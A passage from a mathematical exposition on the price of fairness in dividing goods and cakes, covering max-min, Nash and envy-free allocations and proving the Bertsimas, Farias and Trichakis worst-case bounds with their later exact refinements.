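The max-min allocation takes several linear programmes. After scaling each agent's utility by its maximum achievable utility, the planner solves

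$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to}\quad u_i \ge t \text{ for every agent } i,\quad \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1,\quad x_{ig} \ge 0$$

The planner then solves one more programme per agent to check whether that agent could get more than *t* while everyone else gets at least *t*. The planner fixes the utility of those who cannot at *t* and maximises the lowest utility among the rest. Each round fixes at least one agent's utility, because if every remaining agent could get more than *t* in some allocation, the average of those allocations would give them all more than *t*, and *t* would not have been the maximum. The procedure therefore ends after at most *n* rounds. Bea, Carl and Dora's cake from the previous section takes two rounds, because only Dora can get more after the first.

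### Three agents and two goods

A small example shows how the three calculations differ. Agents A and B are specialists, with A wanting only good 1 and B wanting only good 2. Agent C is a generalist who values each good at 1/2. Every agent values the two goods together at 1, so the utilities are already scaled.

The utilitarian optimum gives good 1 to A and good 2 to B, for a total of 2. C gets nothing and envies both.

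Raising C's utility by 1 takes two units of goods, because C values each unit at 1/2, and each of those units would be worth 1 to A or B. So $u_A + u_B \le 2 - 2u_C$, and the total is at most $2 - u_C$. The best envy-free allocation therefore gives C as little utility as fairness allows. If both goods are fully allocated and C envies nobody, C's bundle must be worth at least a third of C's value for all the goods, which is 1/3. The total is then at most 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. Giving C a third of each good, and A and B the remaining two thirds of the good each wants, reaches this bound. C values all three bundles at 1/3, and A and B have no envy because each has most of the only good it wants. Throwing away some of the goods would not help, because it would lose more utility than it gained.

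This is also the Nash allocation. It passes the price test with a price of 1.5 for each good, because the ratio of value to utility is 1/(2/3) = 1.5 for A and B and (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 for C.

For the max-min allocation, every agent must reach at least *t*. The inequality $u_A + u_B + 2u_C \le 2$ then gives 4*t* ≤ 2, so *t* is at most 1/2. C reaches 1/2 by taking half of each good, which leaves A and B with 1/2 each. No agent can then gain without another losing, so the procedure ends after the first round.

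| Allocation | A | B | C | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Best envy-free, Nash | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1.2 |
| Max-min | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 4/3 |

The section on worst-case bounds for envy-free division comes back to this problem as an extreme case.

### What a single no-envy constraint costs

Software that solves a linear programme also returns a multiplier for each constraint, which is the amount the total would rise if the planner relaxed that constraint by one unit. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint does not lower the total.

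When Alice and George divide the cake, only George's constraint lowers total utility. He needs one more unit of utility than the utilitarian optimum gives him, and giving it to him takes 1.5 units from Alice, so the total falls by half a unit for every unit he gains.

The software would report a multiplier of 1/4, however, because the no-envy constraint measures the gap between George's value for his own bundle and his value for Alice's. Each unit of value he gains also lowers his value for her bundle by one unit, so the gap closes by two. The gap is 2 at the optimum, and 2 × 1/4 is again 0.5. If the planner instead writes the constraint as "George gets at least 5", the multiplier is 1/2.

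In the three-agent problem, C's constraints towards A and B each have a multiplier of 1/3, and the other four constraints have a multiplier of zero. A planner who let C envy A by 0.03 would therefore gain 0.01 in total utility.

With two agents, the multiplier follows from a rule by Cohler and colleagues. The planner starts at the utilitarian optimum. If one agent has less than half of its total value, the planner transfers parts to that agent, in decreasing order of the ratio of its value to the other agent's, until it reaches half. At a ratio of *r*, total utility falls by 1/*r* − 1 for each unit the agent gains. For George and the chocolate, *r* = 6/9 and the loss is 1/2 per unit.

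Multipliers can change as the planner moves further from the optimum. Suppose the chocolate has a milk part, worth 5 to Alice and 4 to George, and a dark part, worth 4 to her and 2 to him. The ratios of his value to hers are 0.8 and 0.5, so George should get milk chocolate first, which lowers total utility by 1/4 for each unit he gains. A quarter of the milk part gives him his missing unit, the total is 12.75, and the price falls from 1.04 to 1.02. If he needed more than the whole milk part, each further unit would come from the dark part and lower total utility by 1. A multiplier therefore reliably predicts the effect of small changes in a rule, but it can understate the loss from tightening the rule a lot.

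### Cakes with varying value

A cake is often a single stretch of something, such as land along a road or a day of access to a shared machine. An agent's value density is the value per unit of length at each point. When every agent's density is a step function, Cohler and colleagues mark each point where anyone's density changes and treat the stretches between neighbouring marks as separate goods. The linear programme above then gives the best envy-free allocation exactly, in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

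If the densities slope, the method fails because the value of half a stretch depends on which half it is. For two agents, the ratio rule still finds the best envy-free allocation when the densities are straight lines between marks. But the cuts may fall at irrational points even when all the data are rational, so a computer has to approximate them. Cohler and colleagues allow a tiny amount of envy and get a total at least as high as the best envy-free total. For any number of agents and fairly general densities, they approximate the densities with fine steps and find an allocation with envy of at most ε and a total no more than ε below the best envy-free one. The computation grows with 1/ε.

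All this assumes that the agents have described their values in full. Many classic cake-cutting procedures only ask questions, such as what a given interval is worth to an agent. *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions* (Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim, 2012) proves that no deterministic procedure of this kind can guarantee more than about 1/*n* of the highest total. If all the agents answer as if they valued the cake evenly, the procedure stops with a total of 1. Yet every interval it asked about could contain thin slivers that only one agent wants, and giving each sliver to that agent would bring the total close to *n*. Such questions are enough to find a proportional division, but not to calculate its price.

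### Connected pieces

The linear programme may cut a cake into many scattered fragments, which is no use to someone who wants a plot of land. Aumann and colleagues show that finding the highest total utility becomes NP-hard when each agent must get a single interval, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Finding the highest minimum utility is also NP-hard, as is approximating it within any factor smaller than 2.

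The polynomial-time algorithm by Aumann and colleagues guarantees about an eighth of the maximum total utility. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* improves this to about half, and also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P = NP. An approximation within a factor of 2 is too coarse for computing the price of fairness, which is often below 1.1. When there are few agents, Aumann and colleagues can get as close to the maximum as one likes, because the running time is exponential only in the number of agents.

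The denominator is also hard to compute. Bei, Chen and colleagues prove in *Optimal Proportional Cake Cutting with Connected Pieces* that finding the best proportional division is NP-hard with step-function densities. With unscaled utilities, even getting within a factor of order √*n* is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from choosing the order of the agents along the cake. Once the order is fixed, their algorithm finds the best proportional division in polynomial time, so a planner with five agents can try all 120 orders.

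A connected envy-free division always exists under mild assumptions, but *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019) shows that deciding whether one exists for a given order of the agents is NP-hard. A later section covers the corresponding results for indivisible goods.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to use a fair allocation that is not the best one. In the three-agent problem, the max-min allocation happens to be envy-free, so someone might report 4/3 as the price of envy-freeness when it is 1.2. Splitting both goods equally is also envy-free and would give a price of 2. Mixing the allocation with a little of the utilitarian optimum can reveal the mistake. If the mixture is still fair, its higher total shows that the original was not the best. Mixing two thirds of the max-min allocation with one third of the optimum gives exactly (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).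 If the mixture is unfair, the original may still not be the best. With Alice and George's cake, any step from an equal split towards the optimum takes George below half, yet a better envy-free allocation exists.

As another check, the price of equitability must be at least the price of envy-freeness when densities are piecewise linear, because Brams and colleagues prove that the best equitable total then never exceeds the best envy-free total. Suppose that each agent has utility *C* in the best equitable allocation. Treat the *n* bundles as goods in a market where each agent has a budget of 1/*n* and the prices add up to 1. An agent whose original bundle costs *p* could spend its whole budget on that bundle, so it ends up with at least *C*/(*np*). The sum of these amounts over all agents is smallest when all prices are equal, and it is then *nC*, the equitable total. The market outcome is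 envy-free because everyone has the same budget.

It is easy to mix scales when values come in different units. If Alice's values are $90 and $10, the allocation with the highest dollar total gives her the whole cake. The scaled utilities add up to 10 for this allocation and 12.5 for the best envy-free one, which gives a price of 0.8, but a price cannot be below 1. Dividing the $100 optimum by the scaled 12.5 gives a price of 8, which is also impossible. When each agent's value for the whole cake is scaled to 1, two agents' total is at most 2 and an envy-free division of the whole cake has a total of at least 1, so the price is at most 2.

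Leaving goods unallocated can also make the computed price too high. If an envy-free allocation leaves over part of a good that someone values, splitting that part equally among all the agents raises the total utility without creating envy, so the original allocation was not the best envy-free one. This argument does not apply to equitability, as Dora's nut part showed.

Another exception arises when each person must get a connected piece. *Throw One's Cake --- and Have It Too* (2011) shows that discarding some cake can then raise the total value that an envy-free division reaches. Suppose a cake has four parts in a row. Ann wants only the first and Bob only the third, and each values that part at 1. Carl values the four parts at 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. If the planner throws away the second part, Ann can have the first, Bob the third and Carl the fourth, with no envy and a total of 2.3. If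 the planner has to hand out everything, Carl needs at least a third of the cake's value to him to avoid envy, so he must also take a ninth of the third part from Bob, and the total falls to about 2.22.

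## The Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis bounds

A planner often has to choose a fairness rule before learning the agents' values, or for a long series of problems in which the values keep changing. The price of fairness for any one problem is then unknown, but Bertsimas and colleagues proved upper bounds on it for the Nash and max-min allocations. These bounds on the loss of total utility depend only on the number of agents.

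### The theorem

Suppose that *n* agents, at least two, share some resources. Their utility set is convex and compact, where compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own edge. All agents have the same maximum achievable utility, and it is above zero. Then the relative loss satisfies

$$\text{loss}_{\text{Nash}} \le 1 - \frac{2\sqrt n - 1}{n} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)^2, \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{max-min}} \le 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

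As ratios, the price is at most $n/(2\sqrt n - 1)$ for the Nash allocation and $(n+1)^2/(4n)$ for the max-min allocation.

The theorem holds for any number of goods and however the agents' tastes differ. It covers divisible goods with additive utilities, and also indivisible goods if the planner may draw lots between allocations and each agent's utility is its expected utility, because the utility set is convex in both cases. Without convexity, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% even for two agents, as the section on symmetric utilities shows. Scaling the utilities makes the agents' maximum utilities equal. A later section covers utilities measured in dollars or life years, where the maxima may differ.

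A simpler argument gives weaker bounds than the theorem. The Nash and max-min allocations both give every agent at least 1/*n* of its maximum utility, so if each maximum is scaled to 1, the total under either allocation is at least 1. The highest total is at most *n*, so the price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two agents and 80% for five. The theorem lowers these bounds to 8.6% and 30.6% for the Nash allocation, and to 11.1% and 44.4% for the max-min allocation.

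### Proof for the Nash allocation

Both proofs use two simplifications. The first scales utilities so that every agent's maximum is 1, which does not change the loss because the maxima were already equal. The second lets the planner discard resources, so if a combination of utilities is possible, every lower one is too. This adds only wasteful combinations, which none of the three rules (utilitarian, Nash and max-min) would select.

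Let $u_i$ be agent *i*'s utility in the Nash allocation and let $v$ be any other combination in the utility set. As the first section stated, the percentage gains and losses from $u$ to $v$ never add up to more than zero when the set is convex. Otherwise a small step from $u$ towards $v$ would raise the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which the Nash allocation already maximises. Therefore

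$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n$$

The combinations that make the two sides equal form a plane, or a line when there are two agents. The utility set lies on one side of this plane and touches it at the Nash allocation. Alice and George's scaled Nash utilities are 0.75 and 0.5, so their line is $v_A/0.75 + v_G/0.5 = 2$. It runs along the edge of their utility set from (0.9, 0.4) to (0, 1).

The inequality also guarantees every agent a Nash utility of at least 1/*n*. One feasible allocation gives agent *i* a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, and applying the inequality to it gives $1/u_i \le n$.

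The plane limits the highest total too. No total can exceed the solution of

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n, \quad 0 \le v_i \le 1$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack as much value as possible into a bag of limited capacity, and the last item can be cut to fit. Here the capacity is *n*, and each agent is an item with value 1 and size $1/u_i$. The best method is to pack the smallest items first, which are the agents with the highest Nash utilities, and to cut the first item that doesn't fit whole.

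For Alice and George the capacity is 2. Alice takes up 4/3 and George 2, so the bag holds all of Alice and a third of George, for a total of 4/3. Their true optimum is 1.3, because their cake does not allow the utilities (1, 1/3). Their Nash utilities add up to 1.25, and these alone are enough to show that the loss is at most 1 − 1.25/1.333, or 6.25%. The actual loss is 3.8%.

It remains to find the Nash utilities that make the loss largest. Bertsimas and colleagues do this by reducing the *n* utilities to two numbers, one of which is the knapsack total, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound more quickly. It states that $(\sum a_i b_i)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$ for any numbers. Let $v$ now be the utilitarian optimum and *y* its total, and take $a_i = \sqrt{v_i/u_i}$ and $b_i = \sqrt{v_i u_i}$. Then

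$$y^2 \le \Big(\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i v_i u_i\Big) \le n \sum_i v_i u_i$$

so $\sum v_i u_i$ is at least $y^2/n$. Since each $u_i$ is at least 1/*n* and no $v_i$ exceeds 1, $\sum (1 - v_i)\,u_i$ is at least $(n-y)/n$. Adding the two gives the Nash total:

$$\sum_i u_i \ \ge\ \frac{y^2}{n} + 1 - \frac{y}{n}$$

Dividing by *y* gives the share of the optimum that the Nash allocation keeps:

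$$\frac{\text{Nash total}}{\text{optimum}} \ \ge\ \frac{y}{n} + \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{n}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $y = \sqrt n$, where its derivative, $1/n - 1/y^2$, is zero. Its value there is $(2\sqrt n - 1)/n$, which proves the bound.

The same inequality limits the loss from fairness to $(1 - 1/y)(1 - y/n)$. This is zero at *y* = *n*, when all the agents can have their maximum at once, and at *y* = 1, when no division has a higher total than giving everything to one agent. The largest losses occur between these values, where some agents interfere with each other much more than others do.

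### Proof for the max-min allocation

Let φ be the highest utility that all the agents can have at once. It is at least 1/*n*, because the planner can average the *n* allocations that each give one agent its maximum. The max-min allocation gives every agent at least φ, so its total utility is at least *n*φ.

The point where every agent has φ lies on the edge of the utility set. A convex set has a plane through each point of its edge that leaves the whole set on one side. In this case, there are weights $\gamma_i$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

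$$\sum_i \gamma_i v_i \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in the utility set}$$

No weight is negative. If agent *i*'s weight were negative, the planner could throw away resources to lower that agent's utility from φ, which would raise the weighted sum above its maximum of φ. No weight exceeds φ, because when agent *i* has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0, the weighted sum equals agent *i*'s weight.

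Now take the utilitarian optimum $v$, with total *y*, and consider how far each agent falls short of its maximum. Because the weights are at most φ and the shortfalls $1 - v_i$ are never negative,

$$\varphi \sum_i (1 - v_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i \gamma_i (1 - v_i) \ \ge\ 1 - \varphi$$

The sum on the left is *n* − *y*, so *y* is at most *n* + 1 − 1/φ. Dividing this by the fair total gives

$$\text{price} \ \le\ \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{\varphi}\left(n + 1 - \frac{1}{\varphi}\right)$$

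The right-hand side is a parabola in 1/φ that peaks at 1/φ = (*n* + 1)/2. The worst common level is therefore φ = 2/(*n* + 1), where the price is $(n+1)^2/(4n)$, matching the theorem.

For Alice and George, φ is 0.6 and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Their optimum is at most 3 − 1/0.6 = 1.333, so the loss from the max-min allocation is at most 10%. The actual loss is 7.7%, since the max-min total is 12 and the optimal total is 13.

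### Networks that reach the bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their bounds on a problem from communication networks. The network has *k* links in a row, and each link can carry one unit of data per second. The agents are data flows, and a flow's utility is its transmission rate. There are *k* short flows, each using a different link, and some long flows that each need the same capacity on every link. Any flow could reach a rate of 1 if it had the network to itself, so the maximum achievable utilities are equal.

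One unit of long flow displaces one unit of short flow on each of the *k* links. The utilitarian optimum therefore gives every short flow a rate of 1 and every long flow nothing, for a total of *k*.

For the max-min rule, suppose there are *k* − 1 long flows, so *n* = 2*k* − 1. Each link then carries *k* flows, and every flow gets a rate of 1/*k*. The total rate is (2*k* − 1)/*k* and the price is $k^2/(2k-1)$, which equals $(n+1)^2/(4n)$. With three links there are five flows, each with a rate of 1/3, so the total is 5/3 instead of 3, a loss of 44.4%.

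For the Nash rule, the worst network has many more long flows. With $k^2 - k$ of them, *n* is $k^2$. The Nash allocation gives each short flow 1/*k* and each long flow only $1/k^2$, because a long flow uses *k* times as much capacity per unit of utility. Every link is then full, since $1/k + (k^2-k)/k^2 = 1$. To confirm that this is the Nash allocation, note that for any other possible rates $v$,

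$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} = k \Big(\sum_{\text{short}} v_i + k \sum_{\text{long}} v_i\Big) \le k \cdot k = n$$

because the expression in brackets is the total load on the *k* links. The Nash total is again 2 − 1/*k*, compared with an optimum of *k*. The loss is therefore $1 - (2\sqrt n - 1)/n$, exactly the bound.

In networks with *k* links, the max-min allocation among 2*k* − 1 agents loses the same share of the maximum total utility as the Nash allocation among $k^2$ agents. With ten links, the loss is 81% for max-min with 19 agents and for Nash with 100.

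Divisible goods with additive values produce the same totals if the links become *k* goods, the short flows become specialists who each want a different good, and the long flows become generalists who value every good at 1/*k*. The three-agent problem in the previous section is the case with two specialists and one generalist. Its prices of 1.2 for the Nash allocation and 4/3 for the max-min allocation are the highest possible for three agents with equal maximum utilities.

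The max-min network always has an odd number of agents. For even *n*, Bertsimas and colleagues describe a utility set instead of a network: no utility exceeds 1, and

$$\tfrac1n\left(u_1 + \dots + u_{n/2}\right) + u_{n/2+1} + \dots + u_n \le 1$$

Max-min fairness gives each agent 2/(*n* + 1), while the optimum gives 1 to each agent in the first half and a total of 1/2 to the other half. The price is again $(n+1)^2/(4n)$. Although this problem is a worst case for max-min fairness, the Nash allocation achieves the same total as the optimum, giving 1 to each agent in the first half and 1/*n* to each of the others.

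### The exact Nash bound

Because a network must have a whole number of links, the example with $k^2$ flows proves the Nash bound exact only for those *n* where √*n* is a whole number. Bertsimas and colleagues claimed no more than that. Cao and colleagues later found the exact bound for every *n*, which is slightly lower than the original whenever √*n* is not a whole number.

The proof above shows where the original bound is loose. The knapsack step is tight, because for any Nash utilities between 1/*n* and 1, the set of all utility combinations that lie under the corresponding plane and give nobody more than 1 meets all the conditions of the theorem, and its highest total equals the knapsack solution.

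The slack comes from letting *y* take any value between 1 and *n*. The last inequality of the proof is an equality only if all agents who get something in the utilitarian optimum have the same Nash utility, and every agent who gets less than 1 in the optimum has a Nash utility of exactly 1/*n*. If some agent got, say, 0.4 in the optimum, everyone who gets something would have a Nash utility of 1/*n*, and the plane would limit the total *y* to 1. So if *y* is above 1, equality requires every agent to get either 0 or 1 in the optimum. Then *y* is a whole number, and it can equal √*n* only if √*n* is whole.

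For three or more agents, the exact bound comes from using the best whole number in place of √*n*:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{Nash}} \le \left(1 - \frac1k\right)\left(1 - \frac kn\right), \quad k = \text{the whole number nearest } \sqrt n$$

A network with *k* short flows and *n* − *k* long ones reaches this loss. For five agents, *k* is 2. The Nash allocation gives each of the two short flows 2/5 and each of the three long flows 1/5. The total is 1.4 instead of the maximum of 2, so the loss is 30%. The original formula gives 30.6%.

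Two agents are an exception, because *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 both give a loss of zero. In the worst case, one agent gets 1 in the optimum and the other gets a fraction. Let *a* be the higher of the two Nash utilities and *b* the lower. The knapsack holds all of the agent with *a*, which takes up 1/*a* of the capacity of 2, and the space left over adds *b*(2 − 1/*a*) to the total. The share kept is therefore

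$$\frac{a + b}{1 + b\,(2 - 1/a)}$$

This expression falls as *b* falls, so the worst case has *b* at its minimum of 1/2. The expression is then *a*(2*a* + 1)/(4*a* − 1), which reaches its minimum of (2 + √3)/4 at *a* = (1 + √3)/4, or about 0.683. The largest possible loss is therefore (2 − √3)/4, or about 6.7%. This case is the two-person bargaining problem that John Nash studied, and Cao and colleagues point out that the original formula gave 8.6% for it.

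A cake with two parts reaches the limit. Suppose the first part is worth 1 to Ann and 0.732 to Bob, and the second is worth 0 to Ann and 0.268 to Bob. The utilitarian optimum gives Ann the first part and Bob the second, for a total of 1.268. The Nash allocation moves about 32% of the first part to Bob, which leaves Ann with 0.683 and Bob with 0.5. The price is 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, which is also the worst-case price of envy-freeness for two agents.

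With three agents, the largest loss no longer comes from a problem whose optimum includes a fractional share. The largest loss among such problems is 12.7%, compared with 16.7% for the problem with two specialists and one generalist.

The table gives the largest possible relative loss for different numbers of agents with equal maxima, and the price as a ratio in brackets. The max-min figures need no correction because the original bound is exact for every *n*.

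| Agents | Nash, original formula | Nash, exact | Max-min, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% (1.07) | 11.1% (1.13) |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% (1.20) | 25% (1.33) |
| 4 | 25% | 25% (1.33) | 36% (1.56) |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% (1.43) | 44.4% (1.80) |
| 6 | 35.0% | 33.3% (1.50) | 51.0% (2.04) |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% (1.88) | 66.9% (3.03) |
| 20 | 60.3% | 60% (2.50) | 81.9% (5.51) |
| 100 | 81% | 81% (5.26) | 96.1% (25.5) |

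The correction never exceeds two percentage points and soon becomes negligible as *n* grows. Cao and colleagues show that it peaks locally when *n* is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12, because √*n* is then about as far as it can be from a whole number. The difference between the two rules is much larger. For large *n*, the worst-case price grows like √*n*/2 for the Nash allocation and *n*/4 for the max-min allocation.

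### Using the bounds

These percentages are upper bounds, and the loss in a given problem can be anywhere from zero to the bound. A hundred agents with identical tastes lose nothing under either rule, and neither do a hundred agents who each want a different good. A hundred agents lose 81% under the Nash rule only when their tastes have a particular structure, such as ten specialists who each want a different good and ninety generalists who want all ten goods equally.

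The worst-case loss depends on how many agents compete with each other. Suppose fifty pairs of people each divide a separate cake. There are a hundred agents, but the Nash and max-min rules treat each cake independently, so the overall loss is an average of the losses on the fifty cakes. It is at most 6.7% under the Nash rule and 11.1% under the max-min rule.

If the planner knows the highest total as well as the number of agents, the proofs give a tighter limit. With utilities scaled so that every maximum is 1, and *y* as the highest total,

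$$\text{loss}_{\text{Nash}} \le \left(1 - \frac1y\right)\left(1 - \frac yn\right), \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{max-min}} \le 1 - \frac{n}{y\,(n+1-y)}$$

The max-min formula follows from *y* ≤ *n* + 1 − 1/φ, so φ is at least 1/(*n* + 1 − *y*). For ten agents with a highest total of *y* = 8, the Nash loss is at most 17.5% and the max-min loss is at most 58.3%, compared with 46.7% and 66.9% when *y* is unknown. These tighter bounds are useful because the highest total is easy to find when utilities are additive.

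A low price also does not show that a rule treats the worst-off agent well. Suppose there are ten agents and ten goods. Nine of the agents are specialists who each want a different good and value it at 1. The tenth agent values every good at 0.1, including one that nobody else wants. The Nash allocation gives each specialist its good and leaves the tenth agent with the unwanted one. The total utility of 9.1 is the highest possible, so the price is 1, but the tenth agent's utility is only 0.1. The max-min allocation gives the tenth agent about 47% of each specialist's good, which brings all ten utilities to 0.526. This raises the lowest utility more than fivefold but reduces the total by 42%, to 5.26.

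*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* extends the worst-case analysis to the whole α-fairness family, in which α = 1 is the Nash rule and a larger α means more aversion to inequality. The worst-case price of fairness grows in proportion to $n^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is $\sqrt n$ at α = 1 and approaches $n$ as α increases. In the network, the α-fair allocation gives a long flow $k^{-1/\alpha}$ times the rate of a short flow, so as α rises, long flows take up more of the network and the price increases. The guarantee for the worst-off agent improves as α rises. In the worst case, that agent gets a fraction of its max-min level that shrinks like $n^{-1/\alpha}$. At α = 2, for example, the price grows like $n^{2/3}$ and the guaranteed fraction shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, compared with $\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ under the Nash rule.

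In the same paper, Bertsimas and colleagues argue that worst-case bounds can be useful for choosing α, even when past data could show the typical loss, because some organisations need one rule for many different problems. An air traffic authority, for example, reschedules flights for competing airlines under conditions that change from day to day. They think the airlines are unlikely to accept a balance between fairness and efficiency that shifts with each day's data. A worst-case bound holds for every day's problem, so the authority can use it to set the balance once.

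## Worst-case bounds for envy-free, proportional and equitable division

For divisible goods with additive, scaled utilities, the Nash bound from the previous section also gives the worst-case price of envy-freeness and proportionality, because the Nash allocation is envy-free. The max-min bound from that section likewise gives the worst-case price of equitability.

### Why the Nash allocation is envy-free

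The proof treats the Nash allocation as the outcome of a market in which everyone has the same budget. Let $u_i$ be agent *i*'s utility in the Nash allocation. For any other possible utilities $v_i$, the sum of $v_i/u_i$ is at most *n*, as the proof of the Nash bound showed. The sum equals *n* at the Nash allocation, because each term is 1. The Nash allocation therefore maximises the weighted sum of utilities in which agent *i* has weight $1/u_i$.

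A weighted sum of additive utilities is largest when each good goes only to agents with the highest weighted value for it. Call that highest weighted value the market price $p_g$ of good *g*. Then

$$\frac{v_{ig}}{u_i} \le p_g, \quad \text{with equality whenever agent } i \text{ receives some of good } g$$

This is the test that the section on computing the price used to check a Nash allocation by hand. It has two consequences. Every agent's bundle costs exactly 1:

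$$\sum_g p_g\,x_{ig} = \sum_g \frac{v_{ig}}{u_i}\,x_{ig} = \frac{u_i}{u_i} = 1$$

And no agent *i* values another agent *j*'s bundle above its own:

$$\sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{jg} \ \le\ u_i \sum_g p_g\,x_{jg} = u_i$$

Each agent can afford every other agent's bundle but already has the best bundle that its budget can buy. In Alice and George's market, where the chocolate costs $1.20 and the vanilla $0.80, George could spend his dollar on Alice's five sixths of the chocolate, which he values at 5, the same as his own bundle.

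According to Garg and colleagues, Eisenberg extended this link between Nash allocations and markets in 1961 to any utility that has constant or diminishing returns and doubles when the whole bundle doubles. An agent who needs goods in fixed proportions, such as two slices of bread for each slice of cheese, has such a utility. The Nash bound holds whenever the utility set is convex, so it also limits the price of envy-freeness for these agents.

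### From the Nash bound to envy-freeness and proportionality

Because the Nash allocation is envy-free, the best envy-free allocation has at least as high a total. The best envy-free allocation can hand out everything without losing utility, which makes it proportional, so the best proportional allocation has a total at least as high again. For any problem with three or more agents, it follows that

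$$\text{price}_{\text{prop}} \ \le\ \text{price}_{\text{EF}} \ \le\ \text{price}_{\text{Nash}} \ \le\ \frac{kn}{k^2 - k + n}, \quad k = \text{the whole number nearest } \sqrt n$$

The last step is the exact Nash bound of Cao and colleagues, written as a ratio instead of a loss.

The three prices can differ within one problem. Bea, Carl and Dora's cake had a price of 1.00 for proportionality and 1.04 for envy-freeness. In the version of Alice and George's cake with milk and dark chocolate, the best envy-free allocation moves a quarter of the milk part to George, for a total of 12.75. The Nash allocation moves two fifths of it, which gives Alice 7 and George 5.6, for a total of 12.6. The optimum is 13, so the price is 1.020 for envy-freeness and 1.032 for the Nash rule.

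### Specialists and generalists

The worst-case prices do not differ, however. An example by Caragiannis and colleagues demonstrates this, although they used it only to show that the price of proportionality can exceed √*n*/2. It has *k* goods, *k* specialists who each value a different good at 1, and *n* − *k* generalists who value every good at 1/*k*. The utilitarian optimum gives each good to its specialist, for a total utility of *k*.

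Proportionality promises each generalist a utility of at least 1/*n*, so the generalists together need at least (*n* − *k*)/*n*. A unit of goods gives a generalist only 1/*k*, so they must receive at least *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* units. Each unit that moves from a specialist to a generalist lowers the total by 1 − 1/*k*. The total in any proportional allocation is therefore at most

$$k - \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\left(1 - \frac1k\right) = \frac{k^2 - k + n}{n}$$

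Dividing the optimum *k* by this total gives a price of at least $kn/(k^2 - k + n)$, which is the upper bound above.

The allocation that achieves this total gives every generalist 1/*n* of each good and every specialist *k*/*n* of the good it wants. It is also envy-free, because a generalist values a specialist's bundle at (*k*/*n*)(1/*k*) = 1/*n*, the same as its own, and a specialist values anyone else's bundle at 1/*n* or less. It is also the Nash allocation, because the problem is the same as the communication network problem in the previous section, with goods in place of links.

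For any number of agents *n* of three or more, the worst-case prices of proportionality, envy-freeness and the Nash rule are therefore equal. The exact Nash figures in the previous section's table apply to all three, and for large *n* the price is close to √*n*/2 + 1/4. For envy-freeness, Li and colleagues give only the growth rate, √*n*, which they credit to Bertsimas and colleagues. The exact figure follows because the Nash allocation is envy-free, Cao and colleagues' bound limits its price, and the example with specialists and generalists reaches that limit.

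The price varies less with the number of specialists near the worst case than further from it. With ten agents, the price is 1.67 for two specialists, 1.88 for three, 1.82 for four and 1.67 for five. It is 1 when one agent is a specialist or when all ten are.

### The earlier upper bounds

Caragiannis and colleagues bounded the price of proportionality by constructing a proportional allocation from the optimum, without using the Nash allocation. An agent counts as well served if the optimum gives it at least 1/√*n*.

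Suppose at least √*n* agents are well served. Each keeps a fraction 1/√*n* of its optimal bundle, and this fraction is worth at least 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1/*n*. The remaining agents share everything else equally. There are at most *n* − √*n* of them, so each receives at least 1/*n* of every good. The allocation is proportional and keeps at least 1/√*n* of the optimal total, so the price is at most √*n*.

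If fewer than √*n* agents are well served, they get at most 1 each and the others get less than 1/√*n* each, so the optimal total is below 2√*n* − 1. Any proportional allocation has a total of at least 1, so the price is also below 2√*n* − 1.

This construction does not prevent envy, since an agent who is well served may still prefer another's share. For envy-freeness, Caragiannis and colleagues proved only that the price is at most *n* − 1/2. An envy-free allocation of everything has a total utility of at least 1. If the optimum is not envy-free, some agent envies another and so has less than half of its total value. The others have at most 1 each, so the optimum is below *n* − 1/2. That left a wide gap between the lower bound of √*n*/2 and the upper bound of *n* − 1/2, which the Nash allocation closes.

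| Agents | Proportionality, earlier bound | Envy-freeness, earlier bound | Exact worst case for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.46 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 5.32 | 9.5 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 19 | 99.5 | 5.26 |

The earlier figures were correct upper bounds, and older papers still quote them. But for a hundred agents, the old bound of 99.5 would allow envy-freeness to destroy up to 99% of total utility, when the most it can destroy is 81%.

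### Two agents

The cake that gave Ann and Bob the largest possible Nash loss belongs to a family in which Ann wants only the chocolate, while Bob values the chocolate at *b* and the vanilla at 1 − *b*. The optimum gives Ann the chocolate and Bob the vanilla, for a total utility of 2 − *b*.

If *b* is at most 1/2, Bob already has half of his total value and the price is 1. If *b* is larger, he needs a fraction *t* of the chocolate such that 1 − *b* + *tb* = 1/2, so *t* = 1 − 1/(2*b*). Ann keeps 1/(2*b*), and the fair total is 1/2 + 1/(2*b*). The price is

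$$\frac{2-b}{\frac12 + \frac{1}{2b}} = \frac{4b - 2b^2}{1+b} = 1 + \frac{(2b-1)(1-b)}{1+b}$$

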